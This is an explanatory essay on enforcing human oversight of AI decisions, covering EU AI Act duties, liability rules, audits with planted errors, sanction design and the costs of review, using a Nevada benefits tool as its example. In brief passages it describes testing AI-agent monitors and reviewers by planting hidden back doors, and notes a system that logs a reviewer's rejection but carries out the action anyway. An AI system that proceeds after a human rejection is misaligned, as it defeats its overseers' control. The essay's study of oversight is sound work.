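According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and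 keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, breaching either set of duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines apply to "operators", which include providers and deployers but not their employees. An employed radiologist who signs off every AI result without reading it therefore breaks no duty under the Act. A self-employed radiologist could be fined as a deployer, because the definition of that term, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, includes individuals. Each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

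Neither article requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to see, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseers about automation bias. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work and count the bad outputs they catch. Using a checklist takes less effort, but the auditor may approve oversight that doesn't work. A study needs experts, and its results may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and running a study where the answers are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

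The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European benefits office that installed a tool like Nevada's today could therefore have more than three and a half years to comply. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and could still use them to recommend tests of the kind Langer and colleagues describe.

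The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for people harmed by AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring it back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

EU member states must write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so with less than four months to go. Under the revised law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and an injured person must prove that it was defective but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer can't pay the victim less because a third party, such as a hospital's radiologist, also missed the problem, though it may be able to recover part of the money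 from the hospital under national law. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it usually doesn't help someone wrongly refused unemployment benefits. It leaves national negligence claims in place, so a court can still hold a careless overseer or employer liable.

American audit requirements apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could examine Google thoroughly without testing the Nevada referees who approve the rulings its tool drafts.

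When automated monitors flag an AI agent's action as suspicious, human reviewers at AI developers check it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing this oversight by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and measuring the share that both the monitors and the reviewers miss. It reports that nobody has published the result of such a test on the human reviewers.

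### Building an audit

An audit of Nevada's referees could take a random sample of rulings they have already signed and have a second referee decide the same cases without seeing the AI's draft or the first ruling. Suppose the second referee finds that 8 of 200 signed rulings, or 4%, were wrong. If one AI draft in ten is wrong and referees add no mistakes of their own, they are catching about 60% of the AI's errors. But with a sample of 200, the true share of wrong rulings could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so the referees could be catching anywhere from 20% to 80% of the errors.

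The sample is even less informative about a single referee. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and if the referee missed one, the measured detection rate would halve. The auditor can instead plant errors, or include more of the difficult cases and correct for this when calculating overall rates.

The best planted errors imitate those found in real rulings. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting realistic slips in financial briefs, such as a figure from the wrong period, another company's figure or two transposed digits. The correct figures were in the companies' official filings, so nobody could dispute the score. In a Nevada draft, the auditor might change the claimant's last day of work, cite a repealed law or leave out a decisive document. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under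 Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect those kinds of error. The department would therefore have to keep rechecking real rulings to find mistakes that nobody had thought to plant.

The test also needs drafts that a second referee has confirmed as correct. Suppose two referees each receive 20 faulty drafts and 20 good ones. One approves all the good drafts and six faulty ones, while the other rejects all the faulty drafts and six good ones. Both decide 34 of the 40 correctly, but the first needs to read more closely and the second needs to stop rejecting sound work. Across 4,551 judgements, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that elaborate accounts of how the work was done led some AI overseers to reject correct work. A score for accuracy alone would have hidden this.

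Referees should learn of a missed error within a day or so and see the page of the file that would have revealed it. They should then review the real draft for the same case in full. Otherwise, after finding a planted error, they may assume that nothing else is wrong, as airport screeners sometimes do.

Planted drafts also must not reach claimants. The software can hold every signed ruling for a short time, replace any planted draft with the real one, and delete the planted version from the claimant's file. If a planted ruling reaches a claimant anyway, the department should learn of it immediately and correct it at its own expense. The auditor should also check what happens after a referee rejects a draft. Jarmak warns that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and carry out the action anyway.

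### A pass mark of 16 out of 20

Suppose a referee passes by catching at least 16 of 20 planted errors. If the referee catches each error with probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability of catching exactly *k* of them is

C(20, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from 20. Adding this up for *k* from 16 to 20 gives the chance of passing.

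| Share of errors the referee catches in the long run | Chance of passing one test | Chance of failing two tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 63% | 14% |
| 70% | 24% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 99% |

The test separates a very good referee from a poor one, but a referee who catches exactly the required 80% in the long run still fails 37% of the time. Among referees who catch 90%, about 16% will fail at least once a year if they take the test four times. A single failure is therefore a reason to retest a referee, not to dismiss them. The airport data support the same conclusion, since it took hundreds of images to rank screeners reliably.

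A referee who rejected every draft unread would catch all 20 errors. To prevent this, the department could also require referees to approve at least 16 of the 20 good drafts, which someone who rejects most drafts at random would almost never do.

If one draft in twenty contains a planted error, a referee who reviews 400 drafts will see 20 planted errors. Reviewing all 400 drafts at ten to thirty minutes each takes about two to five weeks of full-time work.

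### Override rates and time on screen

Employers already have cheaper statistics, such as how often an overseer rejects the AI's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. This is a good rule when errors are common. If one output in ten is wrong, an overseer who makes no mistakes will almost never approve every output in a batch of 100. But if one in 100 is wrong, the same overseer will find nothing to reject in 37% of such batches.

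A normal override rate does not prove that an overseer is diligent. If 100 of 1,000 drafts contain errors, an overseer who rejects 100 drafts at random has the same override rate as one who rejects only the flawed drafts, but catches only about ten errors and throws out about 90 good drafts.

Screen time can reveal impossibly fast reviews, such as the 1.2 seconds per claim cited in the lawsuits against health insurers. A long screen time is little proof of careful review, because a referee can leave a file open without reading it. Review times are more useful as evidence about the employer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the typical review time with the time available for each decision and looks at how many cases are waiting. If a proper review takes thirty minutes and the quota allows twelve, an auditor can find the employer at fault without testing any referees.

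### Who can prevent the error

Liability prevents errors best when it falls on someone who can do something about them, and overseers, employers and AI providers each control different things.

| | What they control | What they may do under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Their own effort, what they sign | Read more closely, reject more, leave the job |
| Employer | Workload, training, access to files, authority to reject, how often anyone audits | Lower quotas, audit more, blame overseers |
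| AI provider | The AI's error rate, how it displays evidence, which actions it logs | Improve the product, add warnings, restrict its use |

The employer controls most of the causes of poor review, above all the workload. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit in simple terms. If *V* outputs arrive in a week, each needs *L* hours of proper review, and reviewers have *C* hours, they can review everything properly only if

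*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

A Nevada referee with 35 hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 70 drafts. If the department assigns 140, the referee has to skip half of them or spend only 15 minutes on each, and no penalty on the referee can change that. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid.

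Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years when the load grows by 30% a year. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review, particularly in places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit as much as they like. The simulations behind the proposal use assumed growth rates, and a limit makes people wait. But a benefits department can at least keep its AI tool from producing drafts faster than its referees can read them.

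Provider liability matters for faults that neither the overseer nor the employer can correct, such as a screen that shows the AI's conclusion but hides the documents behind it. The EU's rules roughly divide responsibility this way, with design duties on providers and staffing duties on deployers. But a persuasive display and a long queue often combine to make overseers defer to the machine, so the provider and the employer can each blame the other. Holding both liable to the victim, and letting them divide the cost afterwards, would spare the victim from working out which was at fault.

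### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the employer pays for harm only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. To see how the choice affects oversight, suppose a department handles 1,000 draft rulings, ten of them wrong, and each error that gets through costs a claimant $8,000. Quick ten-minute reviews catch three of the errors, careful thirty-minute reviews catch eight, and referees' time costs $40 an hour.

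| Cost | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | $6,667 | $20,000 |
| Harm to claimants | $56,000 | $16,000 |
| Department's total, strict liability, everyone harmed claims | $62,667 | $36,000 |
| Department's total, strict liability, one in ten claims | $12,267 | $21,600 |
| Department's total, negligence, if a signature counts as enough care | $6,667 | $20,000 |

Careful review is better for society overall. Strict liability leads the department to choose it, provided that everyone who is harmed makes a claim. A negligence rule would have the same effect if courts required thirty-minute reviews and could tell whether they had happened. But courts usually see training certificates and signatures, and a department that can satisfy a court with those has no financial reason to pay for careful review.

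Strict liability also gives the department a reason to consider other ways of reducing errors, such as using software that looks up every citation, or not using the AI for difficult cases. The department has less reason to hide audit results too, because it owes the same amount with or without a record of missed planted errors. Under negligence, that record could help a claimant prove that the department knew its reviews were poor.

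Neither rule does much when few victims claim. In the example, strict liability favours quick review once only one victim in ten claims. Few people probably claim over wrongful refusals of benefits, because many don't know that the ruling was wrong or can't afford a lawyer. A regulator can make up for the missing claims by sampling rulings and fining the department for the errors it finds, with the fines scaled up to allow for the rulings it didn't sample. The law would also have to stop departments from protecting themselves from strict liability by passing damages on to their referees.

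### Penalty clauses in contracts

Businesses that buy AI-produced expert work have much the same difficulty as regulators, because they can't see whether anyone at the supplier is still able to catch the AI's mistakes. Bauer models a contractual solution in which the supplier promises to pay a fixed sum if the work fails. (Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and publishes a book that draws on this research, both of which the paper declares.)

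The sum that the supplier promises to pay for a failure has to be larger than the client's loss, to make up for failures that the client can't prove. If the loss is *v* and the client can prove the failure with probability *θ*, the sum must be at least *v*/*θ*. With a 50% chance of proof, a $100,000 loss requires a promise of $200,000. But courts may refuse to enforce such a promise, and the supplier may be unable to pay it. If courts enforce at most *m* times the loss and the supplier can pay at most *ℓ* times the loss, the promise works only when 1/*θ* exceeds neither *m* nor *ℓ*.

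Bauer sets *m* at 1 for the United States, where courts enforce only compensation, so a promise of this kind fails there whenever proof is less than certain. Since 2015, English courts have accepted larger sums if they are proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer puts *m* there at about 4, which would be enough for a client who can prove only one failure in four.

In Bauer's model, English courts recognise an interest in preserving human oversight only while such promises are credible. If insurers withdraw for long enough, and suppliers can pay less than about 1.8 times the loss, the courts go back to awarding only compensation and continue to do so even after the insurers return. This result is speculative because Bauer chose the model's values from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Businesses can also get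 around the limit by making the payment part of the main bargain. For example, a client could withhold a fifth of the fee until the supplier's overseers pass a test containing planted errors.

### Matching the sanction to the lapse

An employer who treats every missed error as misconduct will punish many people for bad luck or an impossible workload. Dishonesty deserves a harsher response, and overseers can avoid it whatever the AI does. The employer could make dishonesty easier to distinguish from mistakes by asking overseers to list the documents they compared with the draft instead of just signing it. An overseer who misreads a listed document has made a mistake, while one who lists a document that the logs show they never opened has made a false statement.

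| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Missed a planted error | Private feedback |
| Failed one test | Retraining, then a second test |
| Failed two tests despite having enough time | Supervised work or a different job |
| Certified reading documents they never opened | Discipline, up to dismissal or a report to a licensing body |
| Organisation set quotas too high for proper review, or hid its results | Fine and publication |

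The early steps cost the overseer little money, but unlike the Haifa day-care fine, they don't let the overseer pay to carry on as before. Discipline for false certification still depends on someone finding it, so the employer should routinely compare certificates with logs. That comparison can't catch a referee who opens every document without reading it, so the planted errors have to continue.

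Publishing scores works better for organisations than for individual overseers, whose scores would differ partly by chance. A regulator could publish each organisation's detection rate, false alarms and average review time. It could also choose the errors planted to test overseers, so that the organisation couldn't pick easy ones.

European regulators could already apply some of these distinctions. When setting a fine under the AI Act, they must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what measures the organisation had taken, and whether it reported the breach.

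### Protecting people who report mistakes

Aviation regulators have long waived punishment in return for information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach procedure. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, which it shares only after removing the names.

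The FAA waives a fine or suspension only if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Staff now file roughly 100,000 reports a year, and these have revealed many hazards. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have improved too, so nobody knows how many accidents the reports have prevented.

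Evidence from hospitals suggests that people report more errors when they feel safe. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in units with better-rated leaders, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. The sample was small, but an employer who punished the office with the most reported errors might be punishing the one that is most honest about them.

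Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that reducing the penalty for people who report their own lapses need not make them less careful, despite critics' objections. Suppose a referee who signs a draft unread has a 10% chance of a $1,000 penalty. If the employer charges $100 to anyone who reports the lapse before anyone discovers it, a risk-neutral referee expects to lose $100 either way, so deterrence is unchanged and the employer hears about more lapses. Complete immunity would reduce the expected penalty to zero for referees who always reported. The FAA limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations and recent offenders.

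Protected reporting is less useful for overseers than for pilots, because pilots usually know when they have descended too low, while referees who miss an error usually don't know it. But referees do know when they had no time to read. If a referee reports on Friday that the last forty drafts got only a glance, the department can review them again before anyone loses benefits. That report is worth protecting even if the referee should have spoken up on Wednesday. The protection shouldn't extend to a referee who had enough time but falsely certified the drafts.

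### What the checks cost

Reviewing 1,000 drafts at thirty minutes each takes 500 hours. Reviewing another 50 drafts with planted errors adds 25 hours. If a second referee also decides 20 of the cases from scratch, at the three-hour average for work without AI, that adds 60 hours. The audit increases reviewing time by 17%, before counting the work of preparing the planted errors. The total of 585 hours is still far below the 3,000 hours that writing every ruling by hand would take.

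Fear could add more hours of work than the audit. If it made referees so cautious that they rejected 45 more good drafts and wrote those rulings themselves, they would spend another 135 hours.

The scheme also has to keep good overseers in the job. Suppose losing the job would cost a referee $30,000 and the department dismissed anyone who failed one test. A referee who catches 90% of errors would face an expected loss of about $1,300 per test from bad luck alone. Requiring two failures in a row before dismissal reduces this to about $56 for each pair of tests. Without that protection, the department would have to pay referees more or lose those with the best alternatives. The department should also give everyone a similar mix of planted errors, because otherwise experienced referees who take the hardest cases will look worse than beginners.

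If organisations had a legal duty to test, they could not avoid bad results by skipping the tests. A regulator could discourage them from concealing the results by fining them much more for hiding a low detection rate than for having one and acting on it.

### When to drop or redesign the check

Human review may not be worth enforcing when the AI rarely makes errors. Reviewing a draft prevents an average harm of *p* × *D* × *h*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *D* the share of errors the referee catches and *h* the harm each error would do. Suppose each error would do $8,000 of harm, and a careful review catches 80% of errors and takes $20 of a referee's time. If one draft in 100 is wrong, a review prevents $64 of harm on average, which justifies the $20. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, it prevents only $6.40, and a penalty large enough to make the referee read every draft would cost more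 than it saves.

Reviewing fewer drafts can make careful review worthwhile again. Suppose software flags a tenth of the drafts as risky, and these contain 80% of the errors. Then one flagged draft in 125 is wrong, and reviewing a flagged draft is worth about $51. Referees could read the flagged drafts carefully, along with a small random sample of the rest to check whether the software is missing new kinds of error.

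Other checks fail because the reviewer gets too little information or gets it too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing only an AI agent's final output won't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that a system act within limits people set in advance, instead of asking for approval, when a decision must come faster than a competent reviewer can make it. The employer then has to defend those limits and can't blame a reviewer who had only seconds to decide.

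Another possible redesign is to add a second reviewer. Article 14 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But a second crew member had no detectable benefit in Skitka's simulated cockpit, so each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's.

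Dropping the human check has a drawback that may appear only later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that as automated checking improves, people benefit less from their own skill at finding errors in research. The Nevada department could let the tool decide its simplest appeals without a referee, but it would then need referees who regularly decide such cases by hand, so that someone could take over if the tool failed. Claimants would also need a quick way to have a person reconsider a ruling, and the department would owe compensation for wrong rulings even though no referee had signed them.
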